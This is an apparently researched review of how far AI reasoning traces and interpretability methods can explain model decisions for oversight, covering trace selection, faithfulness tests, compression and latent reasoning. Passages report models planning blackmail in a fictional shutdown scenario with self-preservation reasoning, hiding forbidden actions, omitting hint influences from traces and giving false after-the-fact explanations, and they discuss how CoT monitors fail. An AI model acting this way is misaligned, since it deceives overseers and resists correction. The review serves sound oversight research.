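Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single prompts into explanations of narrow tasks, and eventually of a whole model. Other groups have moved away from that ambition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and that it would use experiments to measure progress.

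Anthropic's team, which developed the circuit-tracing method, has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

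Lindsey also argues that the need has become more urgent. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and several AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" in such cases, and they need answers before anyone has a method that explains everything.

Practical limits also favour the narrower approach. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, note that transcoder methods usually handle only short prompts, need a new transcoder for every model, and take a lot of expert time. The agent tasks in their study averaged more than 12,000 tokens. They used a less demanding method to analyse why a model chose a wrong token over a better one. They could find a suitable pair of tokens for only 17 to 41 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and the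 results were informative for some of these but not all.

These decisions about research priorities don't show that complete accounts are impossible, and Bushnaq and colleagues have made real progress towards them. But their decomposition isn't robust even for a four-layer model, so a complete account of a leading model seems far off.

A partial circuit may be enough to test a specific suspicion. An investigator who suspects that a model ignored an instruction because of a particular phrase can look for a path from that phrase to the output and test it by intervention. But a six-part graph that gives the right answer can't rule out every other influence, because pruning could have removed the parts involved.

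## Does the reasoning trace that is shown stand for all the traces that were sampled?

The trace that is shown usually doesn't stand for all the traces that were sampled, because others may reach the same answer by different steps or reach a different answer. If the system picks which trace to show, its selection rule also affects the answer but doesn't appear in the trace. A trace can still influence the answer that follows it, but often only a few of its steps do, and it is hard to tell which ones by reading it.

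### Where the displayed trace comes from

A language model writes a trace one token at a time, sampling each token from the probabilities it computes. The same question can lead to many traces. Exact inference would add up the probabilities of all the traces that end in each answer, but there are far too many to list, so systems draw one trace or a few dozen. The table shows four common methods.

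| Method | How the system gets its answer | What the displayed trace omits |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | Draws one trace and uses its answer | Other traces the model could have written, and their answers |
| Majority vote | Draws many traces and returns the most common answer | Other routes to that answer, and the traces that disagreed |
| Best-of-N | Draws N traces and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest | The scorer's criteria, and the rejected traces |
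| Guided beam search | Scores partial traces after each step and continues only the best | The scorer's criteria at each step, and the abandoned branches |

Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic's description of experiments in which its researchers sampled several thought processes and chose among them using a majority vote, a second language model, or a learned scoring function.

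With a single sample, the basis for the decision includes the prompt, the trace and chance. The trace may accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as in case A, but it can't show how likely the model was to reach a different one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant. They selected eight prompts on which its answers varied, and on average it recommended an interview in 46 percent of runs. A rejected applicant who saw one trace might read that they were overqualified, but not that a second run could easily have recommended an interview.

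### Majority vote

Majority voting chooses the answer that the most traces reach. If eight of twelve traces agree, removing any one of them doesn't change the answer, so the displayed trace is interchangeable with the other seven. This is case B, because the system uses all the traces to decide but shows only one.

Traces sampled for the same question can have little in common. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) merged the steps of 12 traces per question into a graph that shows how many traces contain each step. Alternative lines of reasoning for the same answer shared a median of 29 percent of their steps with the best-supported line. Even traces from a single model shared only 37 percent of their steps.

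Traces that disagree with the majority can matter more than the one shown. One question in the study asked whether a tax rule about the children of a taxpayer's brother or sister applied to Alice and Bob. Eight of the twelve traces wrongly assumed that Alice was the taxpayer and answered no. The other four correctly reasoned that Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother and answered yes. A user who saw only one of the eight would have had no reason to question who the taxpayer was, but a user who also saw one of the four could have spotted the error. In 80 percent of the cases where voting and the graph method were both wrong, at least one trace had reached the right answer.

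A graph can make such disagreements easier to find. In a test, 18 students identified the main argument and the point of disagreement about as accurately with the graph as with a vote tally and all 12 traces, but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph instead of 5.1. However, the graph needs about four times as many tokens as a vote, and it is itself an approximation. When the students compared some of its steps with the original traces, they judged 64 percent of those steps fully supported and 32 percent partly supported.

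Agreement among sampled traces doesn't show that their answer is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without a reasoning trace and found that reasoning concentrates wrong answers on fewer options. On a set of maths problems, the same model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, all the samples agree and there is no trace with a different answer to show.

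Some systems also filter the traces before counting votes. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) keeps only a top percentage of traces, ranked by the model's confidence, and weights their votes by that confidence. *DeepPrune* (2025) uses a second model to group similar unfinished traces, and normally completes at most 20 from the largest group. The resulting tally can look more one-sided than the model's own distribution of answers.

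### Best-of-N

Best-of-N uses a scorer instead of a vote. The displayed trace may have led to its answer, but the system returned that answer because the scorer ranked the trace first.

Suppose 2 percent of a model's traces on a legal question rely on a particular court case. The probability that at least one of 64 samples does so is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73.

If the scorer prefers traces that mention the court case to all others, the share of users who see one rises from 2 percent with a single sample to 28 percent with 16 samples, 73 percent with 64 and over 99 percent with 256. A user would naturally assume that the case was central to how the model approaches the question, when typically only one or two of the 64 traces mentioned it. To correct that impression, the system would have to report how common this kind of trace was and what the scorer rewards.

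A scorer's ratings can depend very little on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and Wang (2025) tested reward models, which are trained to rate outputs. Removing the problem statement hardly changed the ratings, but changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them a lot. A high rating may therefore mean only that a trace is internally consistent.

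Scorers trained on people's preferences may also favor tidy reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests that users may prefer simple responses to ones with backtracking and apparent confusion. The paper makes this point about training, but best-of-N sampling with a scorer that has the same preference would also show users tidier reasoning than the model usually produces.

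### Scoring every step

A process reward model rates each reasoning step as the language model writes it. Beam search can use these ratings to decide which partial traces to continue, so the reward model influences the answer many times before any trace is complete.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove that such a scorer can score common reasoning higher than correct reasoning. In one of their examples, which involves comparing numbers, the common approach is to read the digits from left to right. This is enough to judge whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but a question such as "is 0.8 + 3.1 greater than 2.11 + 1.0?" requires the rarer approach of doing the arithmetic. A scorer that has learned how often each approach works across all such questions will score the common one higher, even on the question where it fails.

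The proof uses a simplified model in which reasoning is a path through a tree and each step depends only on the previous one. It makes three further assumptions:

- A path's chance of being correct is proportional to how often the model takes it.
- The scorer knows how often a path is correct on average, but not whether it is correct for the question at hand.
- For the question at hand, every correct path includes at least one improbable step, at a point where a common path goes another way.

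Under these assumptions, drawing more samples makes failure more likely, because the candidates become nearly certain to include a common path, which the scorer then picks. Suppose a common path has three steps and the model takes each with probability 0.1. The whole path has a probability of 0.001, so a 95 percent chance of drawing it requires about 3,000 samples. A system that scores every step needs only 29 candidates at the point where the paths separate to have the same chance of drawing the common path's next step. Step-by-step scoring therefore reaches this failure with far fewer samples than scoring complete traces.

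The result follows almost directly from the assumption about the scorer, because a scorer that could check each trace against the actual question would choose the rare path. Bu and colleagues also caution that their model leaves out much of what happens in large language models.

Their simulation supports only part of the theory. Without selection, 22 percent of paths were common ones that led to the target answer and 8 percent were rare ones. Choosing the best of 15 candidates at each step changed these figures to 99 and 1 percent. Scoring complete paths left them almost unchanged at 21 and 7 percent. This last result is hard to reconcile with the theorem, since at least one common path should appear among 15 samples about 97 percent of the time. The simulation didn't include beam search.

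Selection can thus make a rare kind of trace look typical, as with the court case, or hide a rare kind that is right. As one remedy, Bu and colleagues discuss choosing traces at random, with better odds for those that score higher. In their simulation, this raised the share of rare paths to the target answer from 8 to 19 percent, but 72 percent of the paths it chose didn't lead to that answer.

### Does a trace influence its own answer?

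Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by inserting text into traces. They asked three models 50 questions that call for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item, such as Einstein, almost always appears in the answer. They then started the model's trace with a hint that gave a reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, the "extreme" reason was hatred for humans, and the "plausible" one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The model continued the trace as if it had written the hint itself.

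The experiment ran each question 100 times per model and condition, producing 45,000 answers. Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had not mentioned the missing item, and counted how often the reply acknowledged the inserted reason. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Extreme hint acknowledged | Plausible hint acknowledged |
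|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, so a trace can be part of the basis for a decision. The models' later explanations were much less reliable. Many gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to include a variety of scientific fields.

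The acknowledgement rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every run with a hint, which would include runs where the model had listed the item anyway. Excluding those runs could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to as much as 63 percent for plausible hints, but only to 7 percent for extreme hints.

These results are about what a model replies when someone questions it afterwards. Anyone who read the trace itself would have seen the hint, so an overseer has a reason to keep the original trace instead of asking the model to explain itself later.

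An inserted order to leave out Einstein is also unlike most sentences in a trace. Macar and colleagues inserted milder sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into traces in which a model was planning blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces had little effect on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Tests that insert outside text can therefore underestimate how much a model's own reasoning matters.

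### Rerunning a trace from the middle

In resampling, researchers keep a trace up to some point, let the model continue from there many times, and see how the answers change when the next sentence is different. This avoids inserting text the model didn't write.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 continuations per sentence for 20 traces on difficult maths problems, all from one model. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, calculations had appeared to matter most. But a calculation often just carries out a plan, so the model would do it anyway once it had the plan.

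A model may also bring an idea back later in the trace after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some traces that led to blackmail contained sentences that put the system's survival above ethics. In four models, these sentences were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision, less than removing sentences with plans for the blackmail.

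A reader of one of these traces would probably conclude that the model acted to preserve itself. The experiment suggests that this stated reason contributed little, which would make the trace unfaithful on that point. Macar and colleagues don't regard this as proof that self-preservation played no part, because their method doesn't examine the network's internal activity.

Resampling can also reveal influences that no trace mentions. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a model had followed a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, without mentioning it. They moved the first part of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. This supports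 Zaman and Srivastava's point that a trace can omit an influence and still contribute to the answer. A reader may therefore find no single false statement in such a trace.

In the job applications, certain arguments appeared in the traces more or less often depending on whether the name suggested a Black woman or a white man. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Models almost never mention such a bias in a trace, so researchers can see it only by comparing many traces for different names.

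### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each reasoning step changed the probability of the model's final answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, in similar words. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a sign error and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

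Steps that made a clear difference were rare, about 2 percent of those a small model wrote in the main test. Du and colleagues trained other models to find these steps from the text alone. Of the steps that the better of these models ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent had made a difference when the final answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 percent had when it was right.

A hint in the prompt can make the trace affect the answer even less. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, 58 percent of ordinary responses had at least one step that made a difference. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15 percent did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95 percent of the time. With the hint, the answer was nearly certain before the model had written any reasoning.

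A step may be necessary even if it doesn't change the probability of success. If a model always works out part of a logical formula correctly, that step adds nothing to its expected success, but the answer could be wrong without it. The measure shows where a trace could have gone differently, which is only part of the basis for the decision.

Small samples can also create apparent turning points. With 50 continuations before a step and 50 after it, an answer whose true probability stays at 50 percent will typically seem to shift by up to 10 percentage points by chance. Du and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for lasting changes over many steps. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) also casts doubt on whether particular points in a trace are special. It compared continuing from a point in a trace with starting again on the same total computing budget, and in only 1 of 178 cases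 found a point that offered something a fresh start couldn't match.

### When the model needs the trace

One might expect a trace to be more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this isn't always so. They distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

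- **Level 0:** the model may be able to reach the answer without the trace.
- **Level 1:** the model needs the trace to reach the answer, but a particular factor could still affect the answer separately.
- **Level 2:** the factor can't have its effect separately from the trace.
- **Level 3:** the model has to devote a number of consecutive computations mainly to that factor.

They tested models on tasks such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details. For each detail, they compared how often the model gave the right diagnosis with and without it. If a model is right in 50 percent of runs when given the patient's sex and 40 percent without it, then at least a fifth of its correct answers in the first case depended on that detail.

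In the actual test, which covered only cases where the model needed its trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24 percent. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its traces. When the researchers added each detail only after the model had written enough of its trace to settle on an answer, the effect was 7 percent of its usual size for sex and 14 percent for the other detail, so most of the influence must have worked through the reasoning. These failures therefore reach level 2.

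Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable at level 3, if the factor requires enough consecutive computation. They didn't test this, though earlier experiments in which monitoring was nearly perfect were probably at that level. Their own tests used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. The comparison also can't identify which answers a detail influenced. If a trace doesn't mention the patient's sex, a doctor reading only that trace couldn't tell whether the patient's sex had affected that diagnosis.

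## What is lost when reasoning traces or the models that write them are compressed?

Compression can change a model's behaviour in ways that accuracy tests miss, sometimes by affecting its answers rather than its reasoning trace. Training a model to write shorter traces mainly makes its answers less consistent, and only heavy shortening makes outside influences much harder to spot. Removing or rounding weights can change both the answer and the trace. Summarising a trace doesn't change the answer but hides most of the text, and a model that reasons in internal vectors leaves no reasoning text.

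| Kind of compression | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to write shorter traces | Can change | Changes |
| Pruning weights | Can change | Changes, and often gets longer |
| Quantising weights (storing them less precisely) | Can change | Can change |
| Showing a summary of the trace | Stays the same | Changes |
| Reasoning in internal vectors | Can change | No readable trace |

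### How developers shorten traces

The most common method is to add a length penalty during training. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three versions. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and gives the model a reward of

correct − α · |target length − actual length|,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. ThinkPrune cuts every trace off at a fixed limit and rewards only right answers given before it, so it puts no pressure on traces that are already short. The group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem and gives the shorter ones a bonus if they are right.

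Developers can also delete tokens from traces, or condense existing traces and train a model on the result. *ConMax* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a compressor to shorten traces. The compressor's reward rises with the probability that a separate reasoning model assigns to the shortened trace and, given that trace, to the correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the shortened traces wrote 43 percent less than one trained on the originals, and average accuracy fell only from 54.2 to 53.5 percent. But neither part of the reward depends on whether the deleted steps had influenced the original answer.

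### Losses that accuracy tests miss

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how compression affects other behaviour. It compares compressed models with six originals of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The compression methods included L1, TokenSkip (which deletes tokens), and adding "Be concise" to the prompt. The table gives some of the results in percent. HarmBench measures how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, FaithEval measures how often it admits that a text doesn't contain the answer to a question, and MMLU-ProX measures how often it answers exam questions correctly in 29 languages.

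| Model | HarmBench | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.8 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| With L1 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| With TokenSkip | 65.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| With "Be concise" | 63.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| With the researchers' own method | 65.0 | 75.0 | 65.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, original | 21.5 | 51.0 | 26.2 |
| With L1 | 20.3 | 34.6 | 25.7 |

L1 lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score by ten points but improved its exam results, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed the drop in safety. On the smaller DeepScaleR model, the same method hardly affected safety but made the model much more likely to invent an answer.

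Shorter text can't be the whole cause of the drop in safety. Telling Qwen3-8B to "be concise" lowered its safety by almost six points, even though its responses to the harmful requests grew from 682 to 880 tokens on average. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training may overwrite safety behaviour, or that a shorter trace leaves less room to consider possible harm, but they haven't tested either idea.

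Their own method trains a model on pairs of responses in which the better response is also shorter. It cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 19.3 percent on two maths benchmarks without reducing accuracy there, and safety fell by only 3.8 points. The method may do less damage partly because it compresses less. It shortened traces on the exam questions by 26 percent, compared with 41 percent for L1, and its traces on difficult competition problems were slightly longer than the original model's.

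None of the study's trustworthiness benchmarks checks whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. FaithEval, despite its name, tests whether a model sticks to a source text. The results show that compression changes decisions, but not whether it makes traces less faithful. A model that agrees to a harmful request could still give an accurate account of why it agreed.

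### Testing the traces directly

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did test the traces. They applied the three length penalties to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three different target lengths for L1, which gave 15 compressed versions. To measure faithfulness, they showed other language models one case and the answer it received, and asked them to predict the answer to a similar case, with and without the trace. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the trace removes:

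(accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

For example, a trace that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so its score is 30 percent.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by about 70 percent and cut its score from 38 to about 21 percent, but GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65 percent and raised its score from 30 to 33 percent.

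Most of the loss came from the compressed models' decisions, which often changed when the same question was asked again. In one task, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1 percent of the others. After training with L1, it predicted diabetes in 91 percent of runs for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal ones. The score on this task fell from 77 to 12 percent. The traces still presented a prediabetic glucose level as the main risk factor, but a reader could no longer use that to predict the model's decision for the next patient.

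The text itself became less informative mainly when the two cases received different answers. For those pairs, even the original models' traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and compression lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 versions. This matters to anyone who reads a trace to find out what would have changed a decision.

### Influences that disappear from the trace

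Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability. They added an influence to the prompt and asked a monitor, given only the trace, whether that influence had affected the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed influences and false alarms.

When the influence was information about the user's preferences, no compressed model scored more than 0.08 below its original. Even very short traces often began by summarising the user's views. Scores fell further on medical questions with an added sentence stating, for instance, that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most versions lost 0.1 or less, but all three models lost more than 0.2 under L1 with a target of 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

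The heavily compressed traces failed in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the colleagues' opinion. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the opinion in 40 percent of cases, up from 6 percent. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the opinion as confirmation of its own clinical argument, in 37 percent of cases, up from 11 percent. Leaving the opinion out makes a trace incomplete, but presenting it as mere confirmation when it caused the answer also makes the trace unfaithful.

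An influence that a trace leaves out can still shape its argument. In an example from Zaman and Srivastava, a model was asked whether a coin could be transported along a sea of mercury. It answered no, citing mercury's high viscosity. When given a professor's hint, it answered yes, citing mercury's low viscosity. A reader who saw only the second trace would see an ordinary claim about physics.

The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length, so a minimum trace length wouldn't prevent these failures. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 compared with 0.83.

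### Does cutting filler make a trace more faithful?

A shorter trace could be more faithful if the deleted text did not contribute to the answer, and there is evidence that much of a typical trace is filler. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that cutting a trace at a step classed as confabulated left the final answer as good or better more often than cutting it at another step. Many confabulated steps seem to be narration that the model adds after settling on an answer. GLP's result on Qwen3-8B also shows that a trace about a third as long can be at least as useful for predicting decisions.

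Training with a length penalty rewards short traces that reach the right answer, whether or not they describe honestly how the model got there. A model could admit in one sentence that a colleague's opinion swayed its answer, but that sentence doesn't help it find the right answer, so training doesn't reward keeping it. Removing filler can make the remaining text more faithful without making it more complete.

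Shorter accounts are also easier to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described raw traces as too long, repetitive and poorly structured. *ReTrace* (2025) tested diagrams that organise a trace into phases, and people who used them wrote better summaries of the model's strategy. Their estimates of what share of the trace the model spent checking its work were typically off by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for people who saw only the raw text. The diagrams kept the original steps available, so developers can make traces easier to read without training the model to write less.

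### Pruned weights

To decide which weights to prune, developers usually run sample text through the model and pick those whose removal changes each layer's output least. The sample is often ordinary web text, but a reasoning model spends most of its time processing its own traces. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) therefore added the model's own traces to the sample. The table shows the results of removing half the weights from the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and testing it on 500 maths problems.

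| Sample text used for pruning | Accuracy | Time to finish the test |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 93.6% | 23 minutes |
| Web text | 74.4% | 135 minutes |
| Maths problems | 81.2% | 116 minutes |
| Maths problems and the model's own traces | 90.0% | 35 minutes |

The model pruned with web text took almost six times as long as the original, even though pruning is meant to save time. It wrote much longer traces and still got more answers wrong.

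Using the model's own traces recovers most of the accuracy but doesn't fully prevent the extra length. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, used such traces when removing 20 percent of the parameters in the same model's layers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average trace grew from 386 to 799 tokens, while accuracy fell from 87.6 to 85.7 percent. Almost all the extra text was in traces the model finished. On difficult competition problems, accuracy fell by 14 points, and more traces hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

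Jing and colleagues then looked for neurons that were more active in long correct solutions than in short correct ones to the same problem, and removed those first. This reduced the average trace length on GSM8K only to 735 tokens. Further training to shorten the traces brought it down to 217, but accuracy fell to 81.5 percent.

Much of the added text in a pruned model's longer trace is reasoning that a shorter correct solution doesn't need, so the extra length doesn't make the trace a fuller explanation. Both studies focused on accuracy and length, so they don't show whether pruning makes traces less faithful. The pruned model still writes its trace before answering, and the trace may describe that model's decision well. But it is weaker evidence about the original model, which might have decided differently.

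### Quantised weights

Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. With 4 bits, for example, a stored weight can have only 16 different values. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used three quantisation techniques to test 4-bit and 8-bit versions of six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They asked for two kinds of self-explanation: step-by-step reasoning in words, and counterfactuals, which are small edits to the input that should change the model's answer.

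Wang and colleagues measured the quality of quantised models' explanations separately from their faithfulness. Quality includes fluency and resemblance to explanations written by people. It fell by up to 4.4 percent on average in the automatic tests, and 48 human raters scored the quantised models' explanations up to 8.5 percent lower for coherence and trustworthiness.

One faithfulness test for reasoning in words planted a bias in the prompt and checked whether the explanation reflected it. This test detects omissions, so it measures completeness more than whether the stated reasons are true. Another test, CC-SHAP, compared how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation. For counterfactuals, the researchers checked whether the edit changed the answer. Average faithfulness fell by 3.9 percent for reasoning in words and 1.5 percent for counterfactuals.

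Larger models kept their faithfulness better than smaller ones, but their quality held up less well. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that models have more weights than they need, so rounding may disturb the wording of an explanation before it shifts the boundary between answers. They didn't test this, and the automatic scores leave little difference to explain, since 4.4 and 3.9 percent are close and come from different measures.

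One severe failure is also not visible in the averages. Compressing Qwen2.5-14B to 4 bits with GPTQ reduced the share of its explanations that passed the planted-bias test from 90.0 to 41.8 percent on a dataset of logical relations between sentences, and from 88.8 to 30.6 percent on common-sense questions. On the first dataset, the quality scores hardly moved and the CC-SHAP score improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The 8-bit GPTQ version passed the planted-bias test 92.0 percent of the time.

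Another language model used as a judge may also miss smaller losses. In this study, judge models mostly agreed with one another, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the human raters'.

### Summaries shown in place of the trace

Some providers keep the full trace but show users only a condensed version. According to AWS's customer guide *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its documentation that developers never see the raw chain of thought and that many models return no reasoning text by default. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's summaries are a small fraction of the length of the hidden traces, and that OpenAI also returns summaries.

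Summarizing a trace doesn't change the decision, because the model has already used the full trace. If a second model writes the summary (case C), it can introduce errors of its own. Suppose a trace of 5,000 tokens contains one sentence in which the model gives weight to a colleague's opinion. A summary could describe the clinical argument correctly but omit that sentence. It could also present hesitant reasoning with several false starts as an orderly argument.

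Length comparisons can't show how often this happens. In Parulekar and colleagues' study, the original traces only partly supported many of the condensed steps in the reasoning graphs, which gives some reason for concern. However, those graphs merged several traces, which is harder than summarising one. Unlike training a model to write less, summarising leaves a full trace that someone with access could compare with the summary, though ordinary users can't.

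### Reasoning without text

Latent reasoning models do their intermediate work in vectors instead of words. A normal language model turns its final internal vector into a token, which becomes its next input. A latent reasoning model feeds the vector back in directly, usually for a fixed number of steps, before writing its answer. This takes fewer steps than a written trace, but people can't read the intermediate reasoning.

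Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI, in models with at most about a billion parameters. When they stopped the latent reasoning early on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer, even with no latent steps. Any explanation read from the latent vectors would therefore have described steps that the answer didn't need.

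On maths problems, the models did need some of their latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten tokens closest to each vector and searched the lists for a known solution. One problem required adding 30 minutes of crosswords (10 × 3) to 40 minutes of sudoku (5 × 8), and 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the lists in the right order. They found a complete known solution for 65 to 93 percent of correct answers, depending on the model.

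A second method, which didn't require a known solution, proposed steps and checked whether the vectors changed as expected when the researchers changed the prompt. It produced a verified trace for most correct answers but for only a minority of wrong answers, which often most need explaining.

Researchers disagree about how much such decoding proves. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula can reconstruct written reasoning steps from the vectors, and that adjusting the vectors along the directions it identified improves performance. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns others had attributed to latent reasoning also appear in comparison models that don't feed their vectors back, and even in untrained models. A readable pattern is therefore weak evidence of latent reasoning unless changing it also changes the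 answer in the expected way.

Some kinds of monitoring may not need a readable trace. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to rely on a hint that gave the right answer. They tested how well different monitors could detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. Written maths traces often revealed this, since the answer contradicted the trace's last calculation in 79 percent of cases where the hint had changed it, compared with 4 percent otherwise. Written traces for common-sense questions were much less revealing, because a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option.

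The most reliable monitor overall was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it answers. It usually did better than monitors that read text, whether or not the model had written a trace. Translating the latent vectors into words helped with maths, but produced mostly unreadable fragments for common-sense questions.

The probes were less dependable on unfamiliar common-sense questions. Their AUROC was 0.76 for the model with written traces, and 0.74 and 0.53 for the two latent reasoning models (0.5 is no better than guessing). A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, whereas someone reading a written trace can sometimes notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

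## When is an approximate explanation good enough for oversight?

Whether an approximate explanation is good enough depends on what the overseer wants to find out. One sound proof is enough to show that a decision has a valid ground, however the system found it. To rule out a forbidden factor, the overseer needs a complete explanation or a limit on how much the explanation omits. An explanation used to work out how to get a different decision has to predict what happens when the inputs change. Random errors average out when the overseer compares many cases, but a search that always errs in the same direction gives a misleading result however many cases it covers.

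| Task | What the explanation needs | Shortcuts that can preserve this | Shortcuts that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a decision has a valid ground | One proof with correct facts and rules | Beam search, top-k proofs or a learned guess, if someone checks the result | An unchecked summary or learned guess |
| Rule out a forbidden factor | Completeness, or a limit on the omitted mass | Pruning only what provably can't matter; search with upper and lower bounds | Top-k proofs, beam search, shortened traces, a single sampled trace |
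| Say what would change the decision | Correct predictions of the effects of changes | Any search for a change, if someone then tests it on the deployed system | Near-duplicate proofs; tests on a compressed copy of the model |
| Compare many cases | Errors that average out to zero | Unbiased sampling | Top-k proofs, beam search, a learned approximator with a consistent bias |

### Approvals and refusals

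Suppose an official reviews an approved benefits claim, and the prover's explanation is that a letter is addressed to the claimant and is about rent. If the official reads the letter and finds both facts correct, and the rules accept such a letter, the approval was justified, even if the prover discarded the entry in the electoral register or a neural network guessed the proof. The official has to read the letter itself because a valid proof can cite a misread document.

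A refusal is harder to check than an approval. If a prover finds no good proof among the few it kept, there may still be one among those it dropped. To justify the refusal, the prover has to search the remaining cases or show that the probability of a valid claim can't reach the agency's threshold. A short explanation that is good enough for an approval can therefore be inadequate for a refusal.

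### Ruling out a forbidden factor

Suppose the law forbids a lender from considering an applicant's sex, and the lender's explanation lists the four most influential factors. If sex isn't on the list, it could still have influenced the decision, just less than those four did.

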